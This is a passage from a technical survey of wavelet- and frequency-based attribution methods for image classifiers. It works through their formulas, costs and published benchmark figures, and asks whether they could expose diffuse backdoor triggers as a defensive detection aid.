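*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) tries to identify the target class using only clean images, on the grounds that by the time a defender encounters a triggered image, it is too late. For each class, it calculates gradient maps for several images and discards the negative gradients. It then measures the total brightness of each map, how abruptly the map varies from pixel to pixel, and how much the maps differ between images. The target class should have unusually low values, because its maps should keep highlighting the same compact area, where the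 trigger would go. An anomaly index above 2 counts as a detection.

For square patches on traffic signs, the index was between 3.04 and 4.03, compared with 1.34 for a clean model. The gradient on a clean image can therefore contain some trace of a backdoor, even though the trigger is absent and the neurons that respond to it may be inactive.

Huang and colleagues also tested one diffuse trigger, a translucent pattern blended over the whole image at a weight of 10%. The index was 2.24, while *Neural Cleanse* scored the same model at 1.44 and missed the backdoor. This is the most encouraging result for pixel maps on a diffuse trigger, but it comes from a single model and is close to the threshold. A clean model for handwritten digits scored 1.77.

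It is also unclear why the method worked, since it assumes a compact highlight and this trigger had none. The consistency of the maps between images may explain the result. In a separate test on a patch backdoor, consistency was the only one of the three measures to reach the threshold alone, with an index of 2.9, though it also flagged two classes that were not the target. A diffuse trigger that always occupies the same pixels could also make the target class's maps unusually consistent. Even then, the index would identify only the target class, not the trigger's appearance or frequencies.

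## How wavelet attribution methods work

Five published methods use wavelets to explain an image classifier's predictions: CartoonX, ShearletX, WCAM, WAM and Wavelet Find-and-Refine. Each takes a trained classifier and one image. CartoonX and ShearletX search for a small set of coefficients that preserves the prediction, while the others score coefficients or image regions by their effect on it. None of their developers report testing them on a backdoored model, so we can only infer from the algorithms how the methods would handle a trigger.

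In the formulas below, W is the wavelet transform, W⁻¹ is its inverse, and z = W(x) is the list of the image's coefficients. F is again the model's output.

### Sparse masks

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, introduced CartoonX, which gives every coefficient a mask value s between 0 and 1. It chooses the mask that minimises

E[d(F(x), F(W⁻¹(s · z + (1 − s) · v)))] + λ · Σᵢ sᵢ

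A mask value of 1 leaves a coefficient unchanged, and a value of 0 replaces it with random noise v. The first term of the loss is the average change in the model's output, for example the squared change in the probability of the predicted label. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each coefficient that the mask keeps. Every mask value starts at 1, and gradient descent adjusts the values over 2,000 steps, with 64 noise samples per step.

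CartoonX then applies the finished mask to a greyscale version of the image and inverts the transform, which produces a simplified picture rather than a heatmap. When a classifier labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", the CartoonX picture looked like a man holding a baby, which may explain the mistake.

These pictures tend to be smooth areas separated by edges, because the mask's penalty is the same for every coefficient, whatever its scale. In a five-level Haar transform, one LL coefficient fills a 32×32 area with uniform brightness, while the finest details of that area take 768 coefficients. A mask with a low penalty therefore keeps smooth areas and adds fine detail only where the prediction depends on it, such as along an important edge.

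This rule heavily penalizes masks that keep a faint, dense trigger. Kolek and colleagues set λ so that the penalty for keeping every coefficient would be between 20 and 80. If d is the squared change in one probability, the first term cannot exceed 1, so a mask that keeps more than 5% of the coefficients scores worse than an empty one. When the full penalty is 80, the limit is 1.25%. A one-pixel checkerboard occupies all of the level 1 HH subband, which holds 25% of the coefficients, so the best mask can keep at most a fifth of it.

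A fifth of the trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor, since backdoored models sometimes respond to part of their trigger. CartoonX would then show a fragment of the pattern. If the backdoor needs more than that, the best mask leaves out the trigger, and the picture no longer explains the label. The mask can easily keep a small patch, because a 2×2 square aligned with the Haar grid affects only 13 of the 65,536 coefficients of a 256×256 image.

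The replacement noise could also hide a dense trigger. CartoonX matches the noise to the mean and spread of all coefficients at the same scale, whatever their orientation. A checkerboard trigger that alternately adds and subtracts 3 brightness levels adds 6 to every level 1 HH coefficient. If the HL and LH coefficients average zero, the mean for the scale rises by 2, and so does the mean of the noise. Replacing all the trigger's coefficients with noise would therefore leave a third of the trigger in place on average, and the model might still respond to it.

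A trigger can also be lost in the CartoonX picture because the picture is greyscale. FTrojan's trigger almost vanishes when an image is converted to greyscale, so it would barely show even if the mask kept all of its coefficients. An analyst looking for such a trigger should inspect the mask itself.

### Direction and the spatial penalty

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, found that CartoonX often left blurry areas that were hard to interpret. They added a second penalty, on the total brightness of the pixels in the explanation:

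maximise E[F(W⁻¹(m · z + (1 − m) · u))] − λ₁ · Σᵢ mᵢ − λ₂ · Σⱼ |W⁻¹(m · z)ⱼ|

Here m is the mask, u is noise, F is the probability of the chosen class, and j runs over pixels. WaveletX uses this objective with a wavelet transform, and ShearletX uses it with a shearlet transform. Both return colour pictures, so they avoid CartoonX's problem with greyscale.

Shearlets are elongated wavelets that come in many orientations. The transform scales a basic pattern by a in one direction and √a in the other, then slants it. At a = 1/16, the pattern is 1/16 wide and 1/4 long, so its length is four times its width. At a = 1/64, its length is eight times its width. This shape suits long edges, and the slant separates the two diagonals that share the HH subband in an ordinary wavelet transform.

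For a 256×256 image, the shearlet transform produces 49 full-size sets of coefficients per colour channel, so ShearletX's mask has about 3.2 million entries instead of 65,536. Explaining one prediction of a small ImageNet classifier took 54.26 seconds with ShearletX, 7.99 seconds with WaveletX and 0.31 seconds with Integrated Gradients (IG) on pixels.

The brightness penalty makes diffuse triggers even harder to keep. It adds up absolute pixel values, which favours a few large changes over many small ones. On a 32×32 image, the SIG stripes have a fifth of the energy of a 4×4 white square on black, but their absolute changes total about 12,900 per colour channel, compared with 4,080 for the square. The penalty for showing the stripes is therefore about three times as high.

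Masks of any kind can also create patterns that were never in the image. In one example from Kolek and colleagues, a pixel mask with no smoothness constraint produced an imaginary barn, which made the classifier predict "barn". A defender could mistake such an artefact for a trigger. Kolek and colleagues prove that masking wavelet or shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges in an image with unlimited resolution.

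The guarantee is only approximate for real pixels. Removing the level 1 details from the row 0, 8, 8, 8 in the earlier Haar example gives 4, 4, 8, 8, which has an edge one pixel to the right of the original. In tests on 500 ImageNet pictures, ShearletX and WaveletX produced few artificial edges, far fewer than the unconstrained pixel mask. But neither the proof nor the tests cover faint textures without edges, which look more like a diffuse trigger.

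### Random masks and Sobol indices

The Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM) needs only the model's outputs. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, arrange the wavelet coefficients of a 224×224 image in a square and divide it into a 28×28 grid of cells, each containing 8×8 coefficients. They multiply the cells by random mask values, invert the wavelet transform and run the classifier on the resulting images. Each cell receives an importance score, and together the scores show where in the image and at what scale the model is sensitive.

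The score is the total Sobol index, the share of the variance in the output that involves a given cell, either alone or together with others. Suppose a trigger has two parts, each present in half of the masked images, and the output is 1 only when both are present. Each part alone accounts for a third of the variance, and their combination accounts for the remaining third. The total index of each part is 2/3, whereas counting only separate effects would give 1/3.

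To estimate the index of cell k, WCAM uses pairs of masks that differ only in that cell:

Sₖ = (1/2N) · Σⱼ [F(Aⱼ) − F(Cⱼ)]² / V

Aⱼ is the image under the j-th mask, Cⱼ is the same image with a new value in cell k, and V is the variance of the output over the masks. With N masks and K cells, the full procedure takes N(K + 2) model evaluations. The recommended settings of N = 8 and K = 784 require 6,288 evaluations. Scoring each of the 50,176 coefficients separately would take 401,424.

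Grouping coefficients into cells reduces computation but limits precision. A level 1 cell covers 16×16 image pixels, so WCAM cannot show the shape of a small trigger.

Diffuse triggers pose a different problem because the random masks all keep about the same share of the trigger. A trigger that fills the level 1 HH subband covers 14×14 = 196 cells. If each mask value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average over 196 cells is typically within 2 percentage points of 50%. The model therefore never receives an image with the trigger absent or close to full strength. If the backdoor needs 70% of the trigger's strength, it stays inactive in practically every masked image, and the scores describe how the model handles the rest of the picture. Using one mask value for the whole subband would fix this, but the scores would no longer show position.

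### Gradients with respect to coefficients

The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which Kasmi and colleagues presented in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, scores every coefficient separately at a much lower cost. It treats the coefficients as the model's input by placing the inverse transform in front of the classifier. Ordinary software can then calculate how the class score changes with each coefficient. The method has three forms:

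Plain: |∂F(W⁻¹(z))/∂z|

Smoothed: the average of ∂F(W⁻¹(z))/∂z over noisy copies of the image

Integrated: (z − z₀) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(W⁻¹(z₀ + a(z − z₀)))/∂z da

The plain form needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The smoothed form follows SmoothGrad and adds noise to the pixels before the wavelet transform. The integrated form applies integrated gradients (IG) with wavelet coefficients as the features and a baseline z₀, usually zero.

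Kasmi and colleagues found that smoothing shows which positions matter within each scale, while integration shows how much each scale matters relative to the others. This is partly because integration multiplies the gradient by the size of the coefficient, and natural images have much larger coefficients at coarse scales. A faint trigger adds little to each coefficient, so it gets a high integrated score only if the gradient there is large.

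As with IG on pixels, the integrated scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Kasmi and colleagues state that this requires a smooth wavelet and therefore excludes Haar. The restriction seems unnecessary because each reconstructed pixel is a fixed weighted sum of coefficients, as in a = (LL + HL + LH + HH)/2. The inverse transform is therefore differentiable with respect to the coefficients whatever the wavelet's shape.

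### Hierarchical search

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) introduced Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), which uses wavelets in a more limited way. WaFR searches for important regions in very large images, such as microscope slides, using only model queries. It produces a map over image regions but does not score each scale, so it is not wavelet attribution in the sense of the other methods.

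On an image larger than the classifier's usual input, the search starts with 16 squares. It blurs one square at a time and records how much the class score changes:

Δ(Q) = F(x) − F(x with square Q blurred)

WaFR splits a square into four if its change is more than a quarter of the largest change at that stage, and repeats the test on the smaller squares until they are about 8 pixels wide. It then blurs random combinations of regions in 127 more queries and fits a regression to rank the parts of the image that the search left unresolved. This takes at most 2,048 evaluations in total, though whole slides can take slightly more. At the usual input size, WaFR skips the search and uses 1,024 evaluations for the regression.

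The blur divides the picture into a 16×16 grid and replaces each cell with the average of its pixels, which removes fine Haar wavelet details but keeps coarse ones. The regression can also use Haar patterns to describe the effects of neighbouring regions.

This blur determines which triggers WaFR can detect. On a 224×224 image, each cell is 14 pixels wide, so averaging over the cells removes nearly all of FTrojan's high-frequency component but leaves about 62% of the energy of the SIG stripes, whose cycles are 37 pixels wide. WaFR would therefore underestimate the influence of the stripes even if the model relied only on them.

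The search also cannot narrow in on a trigger that covers the whole image. Suppose blurring any square of a given size lowers the score equally. On a 1,024-pixel image, WaFR would split every square until they were all 32 pixels wide, which takes 1,361 evaluations. It could then split only 140 of those 1,024 squares before its search budget ran out. Danese and colleagues warn that diffuse evidence requires more computation and that the search can miss redundant evidence. For example, a backdoor might remain active when any one square is blurred, in which case no square would look important.

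WaFR locates compact targets accurately. Danese and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect a checkerboard square among other repeating patterns, a task much like recognising a patch trigger. The highest-scoring pixel was inside the target in at least 99.5% of cases, even on images 8,192 pixels wide, where the method needed only about 190 to 220 evaluations. The hierarchical search contributed most to this accuracy. Without it, the share of cases where the top pixel was inside the target, averaged over image sizes, fell from 99.7% to 66.5%, whereas removing the Haar patterns from the regression made no difference.

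### What each method needs

The methods differ greatly in cost and in the access they require:

| Method | Output | Needs gradients | Model evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartoonX | Greyscale picture | Yes | 128,000 |
| WaveletX and ShearletX | Colour picture | Yes | 4,800 |
| WCAM | Score for each block of coefficients | No | 6,288 |
| WAM, plain form | Score for each coefficient | Yes | 1 |
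| WaFR, 224-pixel image | Score for each image region | No | 1,024 |

The first two figures are the number of optimisation steps multiplied by the number of noise samples per step. WAM has a practical advantage for diffuse triggers because it does not penalise keeping many coefficients and can score each of them. Of the five methods, only WCAM gives scores by scale without access to the model's gradients.

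### WAM's scores on ImageNet

Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using two common measures. Insertion starts from an empty input, adds features in order of importance and averages the probability of the predicted class along the way. Deletion removes the most important features first, so a lower score is better. The results for a network called EfficientNet, as printed in the main text, were:

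| Attribution method | Insertion | Deletion | Printed faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, pixels | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.008 |
| SmoothGrad, pixels | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.010 |
| IG, pixels | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364 | 0.303 | 0.061 |
| WAM, smoothed | 0.419 | 0.097 | 0.350 |
| WAM, integrated | 0.447 | 0.049 | 0.370 |

Kasmi and colleagues define faithfulness as insertion minus deletion, but the faithfulness scores in the last two rows do not match this definition. For the integrated form, 0.447 − 0.049 is 0.398, not 0.370. For the smoothed form, 0.419 − 0.097 is 0.322, not 0.350. The main table appears to have swapped the two insertion scores, because an appendix table gives 0.419 for the integrated form and 0.447 for the smoothed form, and with those values both faithfulness scores are correct.

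With the corrected figures, the integrated form has the better deletion score and the smoothed form has the better insertion score. On a ResNet, the smoothed form had a faithfulness of 0.438 and the integrated form 0.344. A second appendix table swaps these two results.

WAM's lead over the pixel methods is large, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. These measures traditionally add and remove pixels, while WAM's features are wavelet coefficients. A few coarse coefficients restore a blurred version of the whole picture, whereas a few pixels restore only scattered dots. The comparison also lacks a control that ranks coefficients by size alone, as image compression does. Such a ranking might score well too, without using any information about the model.

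WCAM's deletion score, where lower is better, depends heavily on whether the test removes wavelet coefficients or pixels. On a ResNet-50, Kasmi and colleagues got 0.017 when they removed wavelet coefficients, but 0.221 when they combined the scales into a pixel map and removed pixels. On VGG16, the scores were 0.107 and 0.178. Danese and colleagues later retested WCAM on a ResNet-50 by removing pixels and got 0.182, worse than the 0.152 for a random map. Converting WCAM's attributions to a pixel map evidently loses much of what the method measured.

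The pixel baselines in WAM's test may also have been unusually weak. IG scored 0.113 on both insertion and deletion, which suggests that its ranking of pixels contained almost no useful information. In the WCAM experiments, also on an EfficientNet, IG scored 0.147 on insertion and 0.069 on deletion, although those experiments used different images and software.

A third measure, μ-Fidelity, tests whether hiding random groups of features lowers the model's score by an amount that matches their total attribution. Averaged over four networks, IG on pixels scored 0.228, higher than both the smoothed form of WAM (0.213) and the integrated form (0.171).

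A method scores higher on all these measures when it finds features that affect the prediction. The measures do not test whether a person could recognise an unfamiliar pattern in the result, which a defender needs to do.

### Fine detail in ordinary models

WAM can also summarise a model's reliance on each scale by adding the scores of all coefficients at that scale. Kasmi and colleagues did this for one ResNet with ordinary training and others with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. Averaging over 1,000 ImageNet explanations per model, they found that the ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than the adversarially trained ones did, as in the earlier WCAM experiments.

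Reliance on fine detail is therefore not a sign of a backdoor by itself, because many normally trained classifiers also have high fine-scale scores. Low fine-scale scores do not rule out a backdoor either, since a smooth trigger such as the brightness ramp acts at coarse scales. Even networks with random weights favour coarse scales to some extent, so part of a model's profile comes from its design rather than its training.

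Kasmi and colleagues used WCAM to compare the profile of scales across images, and found that it varied about as much between images of the same ImageNet class as between randomly chosen images. An unusual profile in one image would therefore be weak evidence of a trigger, unless the same shift appeared in many images.

The closest published example to a diffuse trigger was unintentional. A classifier recognised a solar panel in one aerial photograph but missed the same panel in a less noisy one. A pixel map gave little indication of why. The WAM map suggested that the model had been relying on noise at the finest scales, which was missing from the second photograph. Wavelet attribution ought to help in cases like this, but the evidence here is a single pair of images and an explanation read from a heatmap. Adding similar noise to the second photograph and checking whether the classifier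 recognised the panel again would test that explanation.

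## What changing from pixels to wavelets adds

The gradient with respect to wavelet coefficients contains the same information as the gradient with respect to pixels. Integrated Gradients (IG) scores depend on which features are used, because IG multiplies each gradient by the feature's change from the baseline, and wavelet coefficients change by different amounts than pixels do. For some triggers, this turns a confusing map into a few clear scores.

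### The gradient identity

If x is the list of pixel values, the coefficients are z = Wx. For an orthonormal transform such as Haar, the inverse is the transpose, so x = Wᵀz, and the chain rule gives

∂F/∂z = W · ∂F/∂x

The gradient with respect to the coefficients is therefore the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient. In one Haar block, for example, raising HH by a small amount raises pixels a and d by half that amount and lowers b and c by half. The score changes at a rate of

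∂F/∂HH = (∂F/∂a − ∂F/∂b − ∂F/∂c + ∂F/∂d)/2

which is the formula for HH applied to the gradients. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, prove this for all orthonormal transforms and their complex equivalents, and call it the basis trick. They apply it to the Fourier transform and mention the DWT as another case.

Because W is invertible, anyone with either the pixel gradient or the wavelet gradient can compute the other without running the model again. But this requires the signs of the pixel gradient, and most saliency maps show only absolute values. If the gradient alternates between +β and −β like a one-pixel checkerboard, the absolute map is uniform, and its wavelet transform has a single nonzero coefficient, the coarsest one. An analyst would conclude that the model responds to overall brightness, when it actually responds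 only to the finest detail.

### Integrated Gradients in another basis

Pixel IG and wavelet IG pass through the same series of images if their baselines match, because a linear transform turns a straight line into a straight line. If Δx is the image minus the baseline and ḡ is the average pixel gradient along the line, the scores are

pixel i: Δxᵢ · ḡᵢ

coefficient k: (WΔx)ₖ · (Wḡ)ₖ

Pixel and wavelet IG scores both add up to F(x) − F(b), because an orthonormal transform preserves the dot product of Δx and ḡ. The individual scores differ because the multiplication is done in a different basis. An analyst who has kept Δx and ḡ can compute wavelet IG by transforming each and then multiplying, with almost no extra computation. Transforming a finished pixel map does not give wavelet IG, because the map contains only the products.

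With one level of the Haar transform, the LL, HL, LH and HH scores for each 2×2 block also have the same sum as the block's four pixel scores. Wavelet IG therefore keeps each block's total contribution the same but divides it among four patterns instead of four pixels.

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) point out in *Attribution in Scale and Space* that changing the units of a single feature has no effect on IG. For example, some wavelet software divides by 4 where the Haar formulas above divide by 2. This halves each coefficient and doubles its gradient, so the IG score stays the same but a plain gradient map changes. The rule does not cover transforms that mix features, which is why the choice of basis matters.

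### A checkerboard on a grey image

Suppose every pixel in an 8×8 image has the value 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a trigger adds 0.02 to alternate pixels and subtracts 0.02 from the others. The model's score is F = β · Σcᵢxᵢ, where cᵢ is +1 on the brightened pixels and −1 on the darkened ones. The grey background cancels out, so the score is 64 × 0.02β = 1.28β with the trigger and 0 without it.

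*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes two natural attributions for a linear model, the weights alone and the weights multiplied by the inputs. The gradient gives the weights, so its absolute value is the same at every pixel. IG from a black baseline gives the weights multiplied by the inputs, which is 0.52β for each bright pixel and −0.48β for each dark one. In the Haar basis, the trigger adds 0.04 to each of the 16 level 1 HH coefficients, and the gradient for each is 2β. Multiplying these gives each coefficient a score of 0.08β, and together the coefficients account for the full 1.28β.

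Using a grey or white baseline changes the pixel scores but not the wavelet scores:

| Baseline | Each of 32 bright pixels | Each of 32 dark pixels | Each of 16 HH coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.52β | −0.48β | +0.08β | 1.28β |
| Clean grey image | +0.02β | +0.02β | +0.08β | 1.28β |
| White | −0.48β | +0.52β | +0.08β | 1.28β |

Switching the baseline from black to white reverses the sign of every pixel's score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites similar disagreements between zero and mean baselines in real models, and argues that they are a fault only if a researcher hides the choice of baseline or presents one answer as definitive. In a related test, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found that a constant shift in the input left plain gradients unchanged but altered gradients multiplied by the input. A uniform change in the baseline's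 brightness affects every pixel but only one wavelet coefficient, the final LL, so the detail scores in the example stay the same. They could still change in a nonlinear model, because IG passes through different images from each baseline. A textured baseline would change them even in a linear model.

The signed pixel map from a black baseline shows a checkerboard for the triggered image, but it shows nearly the same one for the clean image, with scores of +0.5β and −0.5β. The pattern comes from the model's weights, so it appears whether or not the trigger is present. The wavelet scores are all zero for the clean image, so any nonzero wavelet score in this example comes from the trigger.

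Summing the signed pixel scores in each 2×2 block would also give 0.08β with the trigger and zero without it, which is enough to show that each block raised the score. Wavelets also identify the pattern responsible, which is fine diagonal detail. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) makes this distinction with a two-feature model, f = x₁ − x₂, at the point (1, −1). IG correctly gives each feature a score of 1 but does not identify the coordinated pattern of one feature up and the other down. In the Haar basis, that pattern is a single coefficient with a score of 2. A pattern that doesn't resemble any wavelet would still be split among several coefficients.

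On a photograph, the HH scores would also include the photograph's own fine detail. If its HH coefficients are typically 0.05 in size, positive or negative, the individual scores vary by about 0.1β around 0.08β, and many will not stand out. The trigger is much easier to detect in the subband's total score. A 224×224 image has 12,544 level 1 HH coefficients, so the trigger adds about 1,000β to the total, while the photograph's detail typically contributes about 11β if its coefficients are independent.

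### Trigger energy and the model's response

In the checkerboard example, the model's weights have exactly the same pattern as the trigger. With the clean image as the baseline, each coefficient's share of the attribution therefore equals its share of the trigger's energy. An analyst could compute the same shares from the trigger's wavelet transform without using the model.

Attribution adds information when the model uses only part of the trigger. Suppose the trigger instead brightens alternate pixels by 0.04 and leaves the rest unchanged, so half of its energy is a uniform brightening. The same model still gives a score of 1.28β, and wavelet IG still assigns all of it to HH, because the gradient for overall brightness is zero. Pixel IG from the clean image assigns 0.04β to each brightened pixel and nothing to the others. These attributions show which pixels changed, but not that the increase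 in average brightness had no effect on the score.

Wavelets have no such advantage for a small patch. If a white 2×2 square lies on a black 8×8 image and the score is β times the sum of its four pixels, pixel IG gives β to each of those pixels and zero to the rest. When the square is aligned with the Haar grid, wavelet IG spreads the same 4β over seven coefficients, with 3β in level 2, 0.75β in level 3 and 0.25β in the final LL. Each level 2 coefficient describes a 4×4 region, and the others describe the whole image, so the pixel map locates the square more precisely.

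### Virtual inspection layers

The closest experiments come from sound and other time series, where individual samples usually mean little to a person. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) put two layers in front of a trained network. The first transforms the input and the second transforms it back, so the network's output stays the same, but an attribution method can score the transformed version in between. A 2026 review, *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, found that this was the only method in the available software that could explain time-series predictions by frequency.

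The technique can also convert existing pixel scores without another pass through the network, provided each score Rₙ is the pixel value xₙ multiplied by some factor. For an orthonormal wavelet transform, the conversion would be

Rₖ = zₖ · Σₙ Wₖₙ · Rₙ/xₙ

Dividing by xₙ recovers the factor, but this fails wherever a pixel is zero. Vielhaben and colleagues treat 0/0 as zero and add a small constant to the denominator. This keeps the total correct but can move scores to the wrong scale. For example, if a model adds two pixels with values 1 and 0, wavelet IG assigns the whole score of 1 to their average. The conversion loses the second pixel's gradient, so it splits the score equally between the average and the difference, even though the model ignores the difference. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black, so converted scores would be especially unreliable for these images.

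In one of their experiments, a classifier learned something very like a diffuse trigger. They added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to recordings of the spoken digit zero and trained a network to recognise digits. The network classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. In an example recording, the scores over time were spread almost evenly. The main clue that the network was relying on the noise was that the silent beginning and end also mattered. The scores by frequency were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

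This is good evidence that a change of basis can expose a hidden cue, but the task was easier than it would be for many images. The normal pitch of a male voice starts at about 85 Hz, so the band where the noise stood out contained little speech. An image trigger may share its wavelet band with edges and texture that the model legitimately uses.

Vielhaben and colleagues also trained a network to detect combinations of four specific frequencies, then measured how much of the positive attribution went to those frequencies. Fourier attribution with IG scored 0.94, compared with 0.51 for the plain gradient. When they split the signal into windows to show timing as well, the IG score fell to 0.80 with windows half the signal's length and to 0.36 with windows a tenth as long as the signal. Wavelets would probably lose precision on pure waves in the same way.

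### Cross-domain Integrated Gradients

*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2026) introduces Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, which extends IG to any invertible, differentiable transform, including those with complex coefficients. The paper shows that, for the Fourier transform, the method is equivalent to applying a virtual inspection layer to IG. With the Haar transform, it gives wavelet IG.

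A small hand-built network that separates waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz illustrates the difference between applying integrated gradients (IG) over time and over frequency. The network has two filters, one that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one that passes those above. It sets the negative values in each filter's output to zero and averages the result over time. For a wave of amplitude a and a filter that multiplies it by b, this average is ab/π. IG over time highlights points at regular intervals, which does not explain the decision, while IG over frequency assigns the whole output to the wave's own frequency.

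However, the second result would hold for any model. The input contains only one frequency and the baseline is zero, so every other frequency is the same in both and must score zero. An input that mixes several frequencies would be a better test, because the method would have to identify which of them the model used.

Their heart-rate test does use mixtures. A wrist sensor records the pulse together with interference from movement, and a network estimates the heart rate. Deleting the 3.125% of frequencies with the highest IG scores changed the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, while deleting the same share at random changed it by 8.53. The ranking therefore contained information about the model. Deleting the highest-scoring time points changed the estimate by only 10.13, but this comparison is less fair because a regular pulse can still be detected after a few samples are lost.

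The results for wavelets were less encouraging in tests on spoken digits, where Kechris and colleagues compared four transforms using a faithfulness measure on which lower is better. The Haar wavelet transform scored worst on both tasks, with 0.254 for recognising the digit and 0.603 for recognising the speaker's gender. The best scores were 0.097 and 0.429. Yet the Haar maps were by far the simplest, with a complexity of about 1.3 compared with 3.8 or more for the others. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen domain can produce clean but misleading maps.

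### Wavelets that are not orthonormal

Biorthogonal wavelets, such as those in JPEG 2000, use different filters to analyse an image and to rebuild it. If A is the matrix that rebuilds the image, so that x = Az, the gradient becomes

∂F/∂z = Aᵀ · ∂F/∂x

Krishnamachari and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to the wavelet coefficients equals the ordinary transform of the pixel gradient only if the transform is orthonormal. Suppose a transform represents pixels a and b as s = a and d = b − a, and the model's score is b. Since b = s + d, the gradient is 1 for both s and d. Transforming the pixel gradient (0, 1) as if it were an image would instead give 0 for s and 1 for d. If a = 3 and b = 5, the correct gradients give IG scores of 3 and 2 with a zero baseline, which add up to the model's score of 5, while the incorrect gradients give 0 and 2, which add up to only 2.

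IG totals still match the pixel totals as long as the software uses Aᵀ. WAM does this automatically by computing gradients through the inverse transform.

WAM's individual scores should depend on the wavelet, but Kasmi and colleagues report that Haar, Daubechies and biorthogonal wavelets gave the same insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet to eight decimal places. This is puzzling because different wavelets produce different coefficients, so removing the highest-scoring ones should produce different images. The software may have used the same wavelet each time, in which case the check does not show that the choice of wavelet is unimportant.

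### Gradient noise and unequal bands

Wavelets can make a pattern easier to separate from gradient noise. If the noise is independent at each pixel, an orthonormal transform leaves its typical size unchanged but increases the checkerboard gradient from β per pixel to 2β per HH coefficient. This doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. A coarser pattern that matches a wavelet gains more because each coefficient combines more pixels.

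Real gradient noise is often not independent. Muzellec and colleagues found that max pooling leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradients of a ResNet-50. High-frequency power rose at each max-pooling layer even in an untrained network, so the pattern comes from the network's design rather than training. A one-pixel checkerboard would fall in level 1 HH, where the trigger in the worked example appears. Wavelets would concentrate both the checkerboard and the trigger, so an analyst could mistake pooling noise for a backdoor.

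Band totals can also mislead because some bands have many more coefficients than others. In a 224×224 image, level 1 has 37,632 detail coefficients and level 5 has 147. If every level 1 coefficient scores 0.01 and every level 5 coefficient scores 1, level 1 totals about 376 and level 5 totals 147, even though each level 5 coefficient scores 100 times as high. An analyst should report both the total and the average for each band.

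The same problem affects the Fourier measure that Krishnamachari and colleagues use, which adds up the squared gradient in rings of equal frequency. Outer rings contain more coefficients, so even white noise would score higher at high frequencies. They found that ordinary CIFAR-10 models were most sensitive to high frequencies and models trained on photographs of house numbers to low ones. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't seem to come from ring size alone, because removing frequencies above about 0.16 cycles per pixel cut accuracy from 94.9% to 18.6%. Since the profile varies with the training data, a suspicious model's profile needs to be compared with that of a clean model trained on the same data.

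### Saturation and triggers in several bands

The gradient of a class probability often becomes very small when a model is nearly certain. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the class scores, so at p = 0.999 it is about a thousand times smaller than the gradient of that difference. This factor shrinks the gradients for all pixels and wavelet coefficients equally, and using the class scores instead of the probability avoids it. A flat ReLU response, as in the earlier one-variable example, requires IG instead.

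When a trigger has several frequency components, IG can give them the same scores whether the backdoor needs all of them or only one. Let u and v be the strengths of a coarse and a fine component, each from 0 to 1. If the backdoor needs both, the score might be F = uv. If either is enough, it might be F = u + v − uv. At full strength, IG from a zero baseline gives each component ½ in both cases. A defender therefore cannot tell from the IG scores whether removing one component would disable the backdoor, which happens only if it needs both. This matters for FTrojan, where either of the trigger's two frequencies was enough on its own to plant a backdoor.

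Blur IG, a method from Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, measures scale without wavelets. It starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, rather than fading the image in from black, and records when the score rises. In their examples, most of the score for a steel arch bridge came while the image was still quite blurred, and most of the score for a Maltese dog came later, as fine detail appeared.

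Blur IG also adds scale to an attribution, without wavelets. If the blur separates the two components cleanly, Blur IG distinguishes the two cases above. The coarse component appears first as the blur is removed, so it gets all the credit when either component is enough to trigger the backdoor. When the backdoor needs both, the score rises only once the fine component appears, so the fine component gets all the credit. Blur IG would also place the checkerboard trigger at a fine scale, although it would not separate diagonal detail from horizontal or vertical detail.

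### Shifted grids and falsified gradients

Wavelet attributions, like the coefficients, depend on the position of the grid. Moving a one-pixel checkerboard by one pixel flips the sign of both the HH coefficient and its gradient, so their product stays the same. Moving a 2×2 square by one pixel, however, can shift most of its score from level 2 to level 1. An analyst can repeat the calculation with the grid in each of its four possible positions at level 1 and average the results. This takes little extra compute, because IG has already produced Δx and ḡ and only the transforms need repeating.

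Switching from pixels to wavelets doesn't protect against a model trained to falsify its gradients, because if the pixel gradient is wrong, its wavelet transform is wrong too. The attacker can change individual integrated gradients (IG) scores, but not their total. To check a suspicious score, a defender can remove the corresponding wavelet band from the image and run the model again, which doesn't require gradients.

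## What frequency-based detectors have achieved

No one appears to have published an experiment applying wavelet attribution to a backdoored classifier, or a backdoor defence built on wavelets. In the nearest test, *Don't FREAK Out*, Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023) used a Fourier transform to examine which frequencies a backdoored model is sensitive to, and built a detector called FREAK from the results. Other detectors use only the image's spectrum, without the model. These are the baseline for any attribution method, which is worth computing only if it finds more than they do.

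### How FREAK works

FREAK needs the model, a suspicious image and a few clean images.

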